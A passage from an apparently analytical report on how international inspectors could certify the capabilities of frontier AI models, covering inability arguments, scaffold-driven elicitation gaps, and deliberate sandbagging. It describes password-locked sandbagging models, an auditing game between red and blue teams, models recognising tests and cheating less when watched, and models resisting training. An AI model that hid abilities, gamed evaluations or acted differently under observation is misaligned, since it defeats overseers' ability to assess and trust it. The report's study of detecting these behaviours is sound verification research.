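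In an inability argument, a *red team* of testers first lists the ways in which users or the AI itself could cause a disaster if nothing held them back. It then designs *proxy tasks*, safe substitutes chosen so that a model that fails them could not cause a disaster in any of those ways. The model must fail even after the testers fine-tune it (train it further) on demonstrations of the tasks. Clymer and colleagues add three conditions: fine-tuning must reliably bring out such abilities, the model must remain incapable while it is in use, and the red team must be about as good as real attackers at finding ways to cause a disaster.

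*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to hacking. In one of its risk models, a technically minded amateur uses the AI to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice in cybersecurity would. The proxies are two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. To set the passing score, testers would need to know how well amateurs and apprentices do on the same tasks without the AI. The paper attaches *defeaters* to each step, which are reasons the claim might be false despite the evidence. For instance, the evaluators may have an incentive to pick tasks that the model does badly, and a state may have a private database of software flaws that would make its fine-tuning better than the evaluators'.

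One proposal is to test the easiest risk models first, because an AI that cannot manage basic attacks is unlikely to manage advanced ones. That rule would be sound for human hackers but is less safe for AI, which, according to AISI's May report, struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard.

A warning system uses proxy tasks to flag models that might be able to do the real task, while inspectors can treat a failed proxy as evidence of inability only if the real task requires the ability that the proxy tests. One example from Clymer and colleagues is setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid piecework, as a proxy for surviving and spreading on the internet. A model that fails at this might still earn money some other way. Answering questions about bioweapon development is a better proxy for writing a bioweapon manual,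 since it is hard to see how a model could write the manual without knowing the answers.

To allow for unforeseen dangers, Goemans and colleagues treat novel cyberattacks separately from conventional ones, relying on the developer to watch for new attacks after release and take the model offline if necessary. They list two ways this argument could fail: the harm might come faster than the response, and developers have strong incentives not to shut down a product. A rival state could also object that the host itself might launch the novel attack. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing how well the AI can plan, because a poor planner is unlikely to devise a strategy that the red team missed. That test would also help inspectors, but only until models plan well.

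Goemans and colleagues also admit that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and suggest attaching probabilities instead. A rival that did this would have to supply its own probabilities, including its own miss rate.

### The dispute over upper limits

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish lower limits on what a model can do but not upper ones, and that more thorough testing of the current kind will not change this. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of a set of buffer overflows, a type of memory flaw. With a new scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, it exploited 71 percent in a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts. They add that a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks from material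 it reads during the task. They are also sceptical of warning lines, because the milder capability meant to give the warning could appear at the same time as the dangerous one.

They concede that, to rule out misuse, evaluators need only be better than the likely attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. Evaluators could manage this against amateurs, particularly if they can fine-tune the model and the amateurs cannot, but they may not manage it against a state. International inspectors would be in the harder position because they would have to outdo the host, which has the weights and the engineers who built the model.

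Defenders reply mainly with a *margin of safety*. Clymer and colleagues propose testing easier versions of a dangerous task to show that the model fails well before it reaches the real one. They cite GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as a system so weak that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and they rate inability arguments with a large margin as strong evidence. Goemans and colleagues answer several of the objections they raise to their own argument by setting thresholds conservatively.

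This reply is convincing for a model like GPT-2, and Barnett and Thiergart themselves recommend setting conservative red lines and halting development when a model crosses one. The disagreement is about whether anyone can tell how wide the margin should be. Naptime raised a score twentyfold without changing the model's weights, so a margin based on typical errors would have been too narrow.

Clymer and colleagues expect the inability argument to stop working eventually. They rate its *scalability*, or how well it will hold up as AI improves, as weak because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities on their list. Frontier AI has already reached this point in hacking. Inspectors who applied OpenAI's Critical level to Astra could not have certified inability, so they would have had to refuse the certificate or grant it on other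 grounds.

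## The elicitation gap

Inspectors might still hope to certify that a model weaker than Astra lacks the capabilities to be a threat, but a low score may mean only that they tested the model badly, even if the host and the model are both honest. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its best performance. If the inspectors do less of it than the host could, their score will be too low.

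The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the best performance a model could reach and the performance the test brought out. If $S(e)$ is the model's score with set-up $e$, and $e_0$ is the inspectors' set-up, the gap is

$$G_B = \max_{e \in E_B} S(e) - S(e_0)$$

Here $E_B$ contains every set-up that someone with resources $B$ (staff, money and time) could build. The gap therefore depends on who will use the model. It could be large for the state that owns the model, but it may be negative for an amateur, who would get less out of the model than the inspectors did. Nobody can observe the maximum, but any set-up in $E_B$ that beats the inspectors' gives a lower bound on the gap.

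### Where the gap comes from

Even the format of a question can affect a model's score. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave models the same general-knowledge questions with and without a list of possible answers. The models scored 9.2 points higher with the list, although he also graded the two versions by different methods.

Tools and scaffolds usually matter more. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. With a simple scaffold that provided a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and stopped the model after 50 messages, it fixed about 33 percent of the bugs. The best public scaffold known to use the same model fixed 62.2 percent. Scaffolds like that often have separate prompts for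 finding the bug, writing test cases and trying again. The model is old, but the example shows how much the surrounding software can add without any change to the weights.

A host can also let the model work for longer, or run many attempts and keep the best one. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that a single SWE-bench task cost between 8 cents and 32 dollars, depending on the model and scaffold. Finally, the host can train the model further on examples of the task. Inspectors can do this too, but only if they have chips, good examples and permission to retrain the model.

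Small shortfalls in elicitation can combine into a large one. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) calculate that if nine separate choices each bring out 90 percent of what the model could do, and their effects multiply, the test brings out only 39 percent ($0.9^9$). They warn that the effects are not really independent, since a strong choice in one place can make up for a weak one elsewhere. Few readers could check which choices a tester made. Only 21.2 percent of the papers on reasoning models that Gringras and Salahshoor examined in full state whether the reasoning mode was on.

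### One benchmark, three scaffolds

The two SWE-bench scores came from different teams, so they do not isolate the effect of the scaffold. Starace (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA is a set of questions that a model can answer only by browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace registered his hypotheses and design before collecting data, then ran five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions at two levels of difficulty, with three attempts per question.

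The first scaffold, ReAct, is a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second, the model acts as a planner that breaks the task down, an actor that carries out the steps, and a rater that checks the result and can send it back. In the third, the model writes a complete plan without tools and then starts afresh to carry it out.

Claude Opus 4.7 showed the largest difference. On the harder questions it scored 56 percent with ReAct and 84 percent with the three roles. This 28-point gap leaves out attempts that crashed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. If the crashes count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. Leaving them out assumes that those attempts would have gone as well as the others, and counting them as wrong assumes that they would all have failed, so the true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

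Starace had expected more capable models to depend less on the scaffold. Anthropic's models fitted that prediction on the easier questions, again without the crashes, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku 4.5, the weakest of them, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, in the same order. Two leading models from other companies had smaller gaps on the harder questions, 17 points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

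Part of this comes from differences in tools. The ReAct baseline had a full web browser and no text editor, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and an editor. Between the two scaffolds with the same tools, Opus's gap on the harder questions falls to about 1 point and GPT-5.5's to 4, while Gemini's is 11 and Haiku's stays at 26. So the study is weak evidence that better models need more elicitation, but better evidence that no single scaffold suits every model, since planning first gave Gemini its best result and Haiku its worst.

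The study has other limits. Starace worked alone, and 15 of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level are incomplete, all of them for Anthropic's models. He kept the reasoning modes off to control costs, so even the best scores probably understate what the models can do. The answers to these GAIA questions are public, so the models may have memorised some of them.

### What the developer knows

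ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions that people can solve but that were very hard for AI models when the set came out. A model's score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard scaffold and 99.9 percent with a second scaffold, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. Both results were published on the same day.

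The two scaffolds differ mainly in memory. With the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of losing them. The better run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000. Astra scored 96.7 percent with the second scaffold even when ARC Prize switched its reasoning off, 34 points more than it scored with the standard scaffold at the highest reasoning setting. With the standard scaffold, more reasoning raised the score from 17.5 percent at the low setting to 62.7 percent at the highest. A tester who raised only the reasoning setting would still have fallen 37 points short of the second scaffold's best result.

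OpenAI had found the problem two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI turned on the two settings it uses in its own products, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. ARC Prize had kept its scaffold generic to make comparisons between companies fair.

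OpenAI had a commercial reason to speak up, because the low score made its model look worse than it was. A host under inspection would have the opposite incentive. It could say nothing while the inspectors used the wrong settings, whereas the kinds of deliberate underperformance discussed in the next section would require it to weaken the model or lie about it.

### Putting a bound on the gap

Inspectors might estimate how much higher a model could score by extrapolating from their own progress. Suppose they record the best score after each week of work, and the weekly gains are 8, 4 and 2 points. If each gain is a fixed fraction $r$ of the previous one, the remaining gains add up to the last gain times $r/(1-r)$, which here is 2 points. Inspectors could then report that the model was close to its best.

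But the gains may shrink because the team has run out of ideas, while the model could still do much better. The two settings on ARC-AGI-3 tripled a score, and the Naptime scaffold raised another twentyfold. A flattening curve would not have predicted either jump. Pimpale and colleagues met a related problem when they forecast scores for early 2026. On SWE-bench they expected 54 percent with little elicitation and 87 percent with a lot. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, they expected 55 and 66 percent, and they thought the gap was smaller probably because far fewer people had tried to get good results. A small gap can therefore mean that few people have worked on a test, which matters for inspectors because few outsiders will have worked on secret tests of dangerous abilities.

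A second method is to have several teams test the model independently. If one team gets 40 percent and another 70, the first clearly missed something. If they agree, the agreement counts for more when they worked differently. Suppose the inspectors try $n$ scaffolds, the host tries $N$, and both draw from the same pool of ideas. The chance that the host finds the best one is

$$\frac{N}{N+n}$$

If inspectors try 3 scaffolds and the host tries 30, the host's best scaffold will outscore the inspectors' best 91 percent of the time. If scores from different scaffolds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the host's best score will be about 12 points higher on average. Ten inspection teams trying three scaffolds each would match the host. These estimates are optimistic because they assume both sides' scaffolds are equally good on average, while the host built the model and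 probably has better ideas than the inspectors do.

It also assumes that the teams do not all start with the same scaffold. Starace's ReAct baseline was the default GAIA solver in Inspect, AISI's free testing software. On the harder questions, it scored lowest of the three scaffolds for four of the five models. If several teams had used this default, their scores would have agreed and all been too low.

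The inspectors could also measure how far they fall short by running their usual three-week procedure on a reference model that its developer has spent a year tuning, then comparing their score with the developer's best. This extends the positive control that Kaur recommends. The result is useful only if the inspected model responds to elicitation as the reference model did, and the differences Starace found between models suggest that it may not.

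Finally, inspectors can add a safety margin. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that thresholds should include one because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. They graded twelve companies' frameworks and found that all scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they accept, often because the thresholds use words such as "severe" that have no measurable meaning. Inspectors need a numerical threshold before they can add a margin, and the cases above give some idea of how large the margin might be.

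| Test and model | Weaker set-up | Stronger set-up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% | 62.2% | 29 points |
| GAIA, harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 (crashes left out) | 56% | 84% | 28 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 semi-private games, GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 points |

These gaps are probably larger than usual, because they come from cases where someone found a large gap and published it. But each is only a lower bound, since a third set-up might do better. A margin of 40 points would cover all four. With that margin, inspectors could certify a model only on a test where a dangerous model would score well above 40 percent. They couldn't use tests so hard that even dangerous models fail most of the tasks, because the threshold would be too low to leave room for the margin.

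### Weeks against months

Inspectors have limited time and money. Ndzomga reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI systems on nine benchmarks, cost roughly $40,000, with at most two scaffolds per benchmark and one run per scaffold-model pair. That is a lot for a university but little for an international inspectorate. Skilled labour is harder to get. According to Starace, METR put in two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and did less for the others, and it treats its results as lower bounds. A state that put 50 engineers on one model for six months would use about 1,300 engineer-weeks, more than 400 times as many as METR.

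Not all of that would be useful, since the hundredth engineer-week probably adds much less than the first. Inspectors also have some advantages. They would see models from many hosts, could carry a good idea from one inspection to the next, and could demand the scaffolds that the host itself uses.

Testers could also spend their budget better. Ndzomga shows that they can drop 44 to 70 percent of the tasks in most benchmarks and still rank systems almost as well, if they keep the tasks that between 30 and 70 percent of earlier systems solved. The money saved could pay for more scaffolds. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that testers usually need more scaffolds rather than more tasks. They estimated how reliably benchmarks rank the underlying models, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise this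 reliability by at most 0.10. The remaining uncertainty came mostly from how few scaffolds the testers had used.

Even if the inspectors spend their budget well, they may not convince a rival. In the earlier example, the rival would tolerate the project only if it believed that the inspectors catch about 96 of every 100 dangerous projects. A rival that knows the inspectors had three weeks and the host had six months is unlikely to believe that.

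### Ranking models instead of scoring them

One reply is that inspectors do not need accurate scores if they can rank models correctly. They could certify that the host's model is weaker than a reference model that every state already tolerates. If poor elicitation lowers every model's score by a similar amount, the ranking will still be correct.

Ndzomga's results support part of this. He studied eight benchmarks with 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, and tried to predict results on a whole benchmark from a subset of its tasks. For scaffolds he had not used in choosing the tasks, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.92, but the predictions explained only 65 percent of the variation in scores. Even in the worst case, about 90 percent of pairs were ranked correctly.

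However, the things he ranked were models together with their scaffolds. A host can replace the scaffold after the inspection, so inspectors need to rank the underlying models, and this is much harder. Hardy and colleagues found that nine benchmarks ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold with a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994. For the models alone, it was between 0.148 and 0.841. If inspectors could run unlimited tasks with $n$ scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking would be

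$$R = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2/n}$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ measures how much the models really differ, and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ how much a scaffold favours some models over others. If the two are equal, $R$ is 0.5 with one scaffold, 0.67 with two and 0.8 with four.

In some tests, the ranking of models changed with the scaffold. On GAIA's harder questions, Gemini scored about 3 points less than GPT-5.5 with the three-role scaffold and about 4 points more with the plan-first scaffold, though differences that small could be noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), the older model GPT-4o tied with a stronger Claude model under one scaffold and came last of three under another. That test had only 15 tasks, and one repeated run differed from the original by two tasks, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the larger analysis by Hardy and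 colleagues.

Evidence on how much the scaffold matters is mixed. In Gringras's 60,112 tests of how safely six models behaved, the scaffold explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in results, against 15.1 percent for the choice of benchmark. But on one set of questions, the same scaffold lowered one model's score by 16.8 points and raised another's by 18.8. These were tests of behaviour, so they may be weak evidence about skill, but an inspector examines one model at a time and cannot rely on an average across models.

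Comparisons between models also go wrong when the results come from different scaffolds. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including those of its publisher, The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Sol's figure came from the standard scaffold, on which Astra had scored 62.7 percent. Astra was ahead either way, but a state relying on the reported figures would have greatly overestimated its lead.

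Ranking therefore helps inspectors most with triage. If a state declares twenty models, inspectors can use a quick ranking to choose the three that deserve most of the elicitation effort. Ranking can also support a relative threshold if the inspectors test both states' models with many scaffolds and compare the best result for each. It cannot show that a model is below an absolute threshold without a reference model close to that threshold, and even then the host may have more room to improve its model than the reference model's owner had. Ndzomga says that his method is inappropriate when absolute claims about capability are needed.

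## Deliberate underperformance

Poor elicitation lowers a score by accident, while *sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a test. A host can train its model to sandbag, or a model can do it on its own.

Between rival states, the host is the greater worry. It has a motive to make the model underperform, because a low score earns the certificate, and it has the weights, the training code and the engineers who built the model. It can practice on published tests until the model's failures look natural. Checking that the inspectors have the right model would not expose the deception, because the host can hand over the same weights it uses itself. After the inspectors leave, the host could unlock the hidden ability.

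A model that sandbags of its own accord deceives its host government as well as the inspectors. The host would probably share the rival government's interest in an accurate test, because it cannot plan for abilities it does not know about. The rival would still have reason to worry, since the model might use the hidden ability without anyone's permission.

Sandbagging can also arise by accident, as Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A developer may try to delete a dangerous ability but only suppress it, or may train a model to stop refusing requests but leave it underperforming without saying so. In the first case, a host could tell inspectors in good faith that it had removed the ability, even though a little further training might bring it back.

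Researchers have few natural examples of deliberate underperformance to study, so they make their own. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues worked with *password-locked models*, which do badly on a task unless the prompt contains a particular string. Anyone with the password can measure the model's real ability and compare it with what an evaluator recovers without the password. Training on a few correct examples recovered the ability well, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its better attempts, largely worked too. But an inspector, unlike Greenblatt and colleagues, would not know which models were locked.

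### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, who work at AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, put evaluators in the inspector's position. A red team of three or four people chose the tests and prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were harmless. A blue team of the same size received the weights and scores but did not know how the red team had prepared the models. It also had one small model it knew to be honest, Llama 3.1 8B, for comparison. The blue team had to estimate how likely each model was to be sandbagging, and say on which tests. To win, it had to assign a probability of at least 90 percent to each sandbagger and at most 50 percent to each harmless model, and give evidence that a referee found clear enough.

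The tests covered common-sense reasoning, hard science questions, programming, capture-the-flag hacking and tic-tac-toe. Of the two sandbaggers, Cedar underperformed on many of the tests and Oak only on the hacking. Some models had odd habits, such as using many double negatives or switching into Greek, Chinese or Arabic while reasoning, so the blue team could not treat strange behavior as a sign of sandbagging.

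The blue team did much worse in the real game than in a practice round with simpler models, where it had caught one of two sandbaggers in 40 person-hours without accusing any harmless model.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate after 160 person-hours, without training | After 80 more, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
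| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase the blue team, which could not train the models, classified one of the five correctly. It suspected every model except Cedar and wrote that only Cedar should be deployed. It would have got three right by calling all five honest. The team probably exaggerated its estimates, because the rules rewarded confidence.

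Reading transcripts did not help much, since Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model. An AI agent that analysed Baobab's transcripts flagged its 49.9 percent accuracy as a possible attempt to look neither weak nor strong. The blue team's mistake about Yew would worry an inspectorate more. Yew was a copy of the honest comparison model, padded to appear larger, and the team found it suspicious because they expected a model of that size to do better. Inspectors who know how many chips a host used will have similar expectations, and a host whose big training run went badly would find that hard to prove.

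The blue team relied most on prompting. It ran the tests with many different instructions, including Bible verses and requests to do badly, hoping that a sandbagger's score would jump. The honest comparison model improved more with these prompts than Cedar did. *Probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, provided better evidence. The team had trained them to tell honest statements from dishonest ones, and they gave high readings for Cedar on many tests. But the probes also reacted to double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on the readings.

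In the second phase, the blue team could train the models. For each test, it fine-tuned the suspect model on one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem the suspect had struggled with, then ran the test again. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team correctly concluded that it had been underperforming. The team also correctly cleared Maple. But it ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking task. Training Oak on other tasks had not changed its hacking score, so the team wrongly dropped its earlier suspicion of Oak. In total, it judged two of the five models correctly.

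After the game, the researchers tried the missing step, and a single hacking demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 points. So one correct demonstration restored both sandbaggers' performance on the tests where they had been hiding it. A demonstration also raised some honest models' scores, by 10 points for Baobab on the science questions and by 10 for the comparison model on a set of reasoning tasks.

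### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

A method that also raises honest models' scores is a poor test for deliberate underperformance. Even for Oak, the 35-point gain was misleading. The password added only 13 points to its hacking score, so much of the gain was ordinary improvement from training.

To detect sandbagging, inspectors have to distinguish a model that is hiding an ability from one that learns quickly, whereas removing it only requires making sure that no model is still underperforming when they record its score. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removal may be more tractable, and recommend that developers rely on it for now.

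To certify a model, inspectors may only need to remove sandbagging, because the certificate leaves open whether the host is honest. They could therefore routinely train every model on demonstrations, test it afterwards, and compare only the second score with the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60 percent and two models both score 35. After training, one scores 45 and the other 70. Inspectors can certify the first model and refuse the second without deciding why either score rose, whereas inspectors trying to detect dishonesty would have to decide whether a gain of 10 points is suspicious. They should refuse the second model even if its host was honest and it simply learned from the demonstrations, because the host could give it the same training after the inspection.

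Refusing a certificate also avoids accusing anyone, which is useful when accusations are unreliable. In the first phase of the game, the blue team flagged one of the two sandbaggers and all three harmless models. If those rates were reliable, which a sample of five models is too small to establish, a flag from that team should have lowered a rival's estimate that a model was sandbagging from 30 percent to about 18 percent.

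Routine training can teach models the test instead of revealing their skill. After one demonstration, most of the models became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the moves they had seen. Inspectors would have to test on problems that the demonstration does not solve. States would also have to set the threshold for trained models, or they would refuse certificates to many harmless ones.

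Detection would still be useful, because a rival that learned that a host had hidden one ability would suspect it of hiding others, and perhaps of keeping a second model elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues also want to use detection to check that removal has worked.

So far, the other ways of detecting sandbagging look no more dependable. Adding random noise to a model's weights can sometimes disrupt sandbagging, and the researchers tried this after the game. On average, the best score with noise was 9 percent above normal on the tests where the models sandbagged, but it was also 4 percent above normal on the tests where they did not. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that the results of probes vary from model to model and carry over poorly from one kind of deception to another.

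Neuropsychologists use multiple-choice tests to check whether patients are faking a memory problem. A patient who doesn't know the answers will score about as well as someone guessing, so one who scores well below that probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. With 100 questions and four options each, guessing produces 17 or fewer correct answers only about 4 percent of the time. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this test to small language models told to underperform. The models favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, which is not the pattern the test is designed to detect. A host could also aim for a mediocre score well above chance, which the test would miss.

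### How much the game can support

The evidence that training removes sandbagging comes from very few models. If the inspectors' training unlocks both of two sandbaggers, the bound used earlier for runs of failures still allows a miss rate as high as 78 percent. Both sandbaggers were versions of the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and other models may respond differently. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot offer statistical guarantees from one blue team and ten models, including those in the practice round.

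The sandbagging models were also artificial. Models that underperform for reasons of their own might be harder to unlock than password-locked ones, because they could adapt to attempts to elicit the hidden ability. They might also be easier to catch, because a model that has to work out when and how to fail may do so in its written reasoning, where a monitor could spot it. The red team's models did not need to reason about when or how to fail.

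A host state would have more freedom than the red team. The rules of the game forbade the red team to train its models against tools that read their internal activity, and no such rule would bind a state. But the red team also chose the tests, whereas inspectors would normally choose their own and could keep some secret. It is hard to say which difference matters more, but a state could certainly assign more people than the red team's four.

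The tests all had clear right answers, so demonstrations were easy to write and results were easy to grade. The same might be true of hacking tests. For open-ended AI research, the ability rivals have most reason to fear, inspectors may have no correct solution to show the model and no quick way to judge its work. Demonstrations of related tasks may not be enough. Training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, but Oak, which was hiding only one skill, showed no such gain. Inspectors would need a good demonstration for each dangerous ability they test.

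### Models that recognise tests

A host can build underperformance into a model that cannot recognise a test, but a model that sandbags by choice needs that ability, called *evaluation awareness*. Evaluation awareness has grown quickly. When AISI asked models after an exchange whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, recognised 12.5 percent of the tests, and its 2026 successor, Opus 4.6, recognised 45.5 percent. Yet *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate at which the models mentioned the test unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. OpenAI says that its models get better at detecting tests with each generation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

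Anthropic repeatedly discusses its models' awareness of being tested in its 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In June, it called the rates of this awareness in Mythos 5 significant, as they had been for Opus 4.8, and said that the model did not always put it into words. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 voiced it significantly more often than earlier models. In an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, released in November, readings of the model's internal activity tied awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card contains almost nothing about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic says that the model's suspicions make its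 behaviour in real use harder to predict, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports.

Inspectors would face the same problem in China. According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect when they are being evaluated.

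Some models show little sign of noticing tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the output of six models on one set of test prompts, and at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers did not mention a test. After the AISI result, though, not mentioning a test is weak evidence that a model has not noticed it. Donnelly and colleagues used a model that puts a special symbol in its answer when it classifies a prompt as a test, and checked whether three families of methods for reading internal activity could predict the symbol. None did so reliably. The symbol appeared on 99.7 percent of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on 14.8 percent of real users' conversations, but on almost none of the tests in which the model had to carry out a task with tools. This is mildly encouraging because those tests are closer to what inspectors would use, but the model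 was mid-sized, and stronger ones may notice more.

None of these figures shows a model hiding a skill. A capability evaluation can still be accurate when the model recognises the test, as long as the model tries its best. Most of the research concerns behaviour, such as whether a model obeys rules when it thinks nobody is checking, but two of the results on behaviour suggest ways a capability score could be wrong.

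OpenAI compared how six of its models behaved on a test of whether they heed warnings with how they behaved in similar real work. Infobae reports that the models said they were in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of the test cases, against 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real ones, and did 10 to 37 points worse in the test. Their results seem to have depended heavily on what they thought the test was for. A model succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when it guessed correctly that it should respect the warning, but 22.8 percent of the time when it guessed that it should resist malicious instructions. OpenAI cautions that it could match tests to real cases only roughly. Still, a model could similarly mistake a hacking test for a test of restraint and hold back, leaving inspectors with results that suggest it can't hack.

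*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) presents the other result as tentative. In its experiment, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated 34 percent of the time on a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7 percent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 behaved better when it thought it was being watched, but inspectors who treat cheating as evidence of skill at breaking into systems, as a rival might, would also see less of that skill in a test.

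Inspectors could try to make their tests more realistic, but OpenAI finds that a setting which seems real to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. Training on demonstrations does not depend on fooling the model, but it may not work on a model that understands what the training is for. Taylor and colleagues describe how such a model could do well where answers are easy to check and keep underperforming elsewhere. Without demonstrations, inspectors would have to use reinforcement learning, which can only reward good attempts that the model actually makes. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, found that experimental models could resist this kind of training, although fine-tuning on example solutions quickly recovered the withheld ability.

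Inspectors have a reasonable chance of removing sandbagging on tasks that they can demonstrate and grade, provided that the host gives them enough access to train the model. They are much less likely to succeed with abilities that no person or trusted model can demonstrate, and a more advanced system will have more of those. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which assumes that well-resourced states will try to cheat, warns that verifying many important properties of AI systems "may remain elusive" even if inspectors can test the right model securely. It may be impossible to prove that inspectors have elicited enough of a sufficiently advanced system's abilities.

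## Inspectors' access and the secrets it exposes

Training a model on demonstrations is the best available remedy for sandbagging, but inspectors can use it only if the host lets them train the model. Each further permission makes the test more convincing but also reveals something the host would rather keep secret.

### Levels of access

At the lowest level of access, inspectors can only send the model prompts and read its answers, as a customer does, so they cannot always tell whether it is unable to do a task or is refusing to.

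The host can remove that doubt by providing a version without refusals or filters. Filters, or *classifiers*, are programs outside the model that block dangerous requests and answers, so the host can switch them off without changing the model. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026 with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. Refusals come from post-training and are part of the weights, so to remove them the host has to train the model again or supply a checkpoint from before the refusal training. Either way, the inspectors test a slightly different model from the one the host uses, and they would want to check that both do equally well on harmless tasks.

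Inspectors can fine-tune a model without holding its weights. They upload their demonstrations, the host's computers run the training, and the inspectors query the trained model. But they have to trust the host to train the model properly, and the host can read the demonstrations. If inspectors have the weights on their own machines, they can train the model however they like and read its internal activity. Even then, they may not know which scaffolds the host's engineers use unless they can see the host's code or talk to its staff.

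| Access | Doubt it reduces | What the host exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Whether the model can do the tasks it succeeds at | Its approximate level of skill |
| No refusals or filters | Whether a failure was only a refusal | A model that will help with anything |
| Fine-tuning on the host's computers | Whether the model hides skills that demonstrations can restore | How much better the model gets with a little training |
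| Weights | Whether the host's interface altered the results | The model itself |
| Staff, code and records | Whether the host has better set-ups than the inspectors | Its methods and plans |

### What each side could lose

The weights are the host's most valuable secret. If a rival copied them through an inspection meant to show that nobody had gained a dangerous advantage, the inspection would have given the rival one. The rival would get the product of an expensive training run for free and could use the model to attack the host's networks.

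A rival can also use a detailed score to judge how far ahead or behind the host is, which the host may want to hide in either case. Inspectors who watched a model use zero-days in a hacking test, as Astra did in OpenAI's test, would learn about flaws in software that both countries use. An ally would probably report the flaws to the software's maker, but a rival might keep them secret.

The inspectors also have a secret to protect, their test tasks. If the tests run on the host's computers, the host can record all the tasks and train its next model on them. A set of two-month tasks that had taken ten person-years to time might then be usable in only one inspection.

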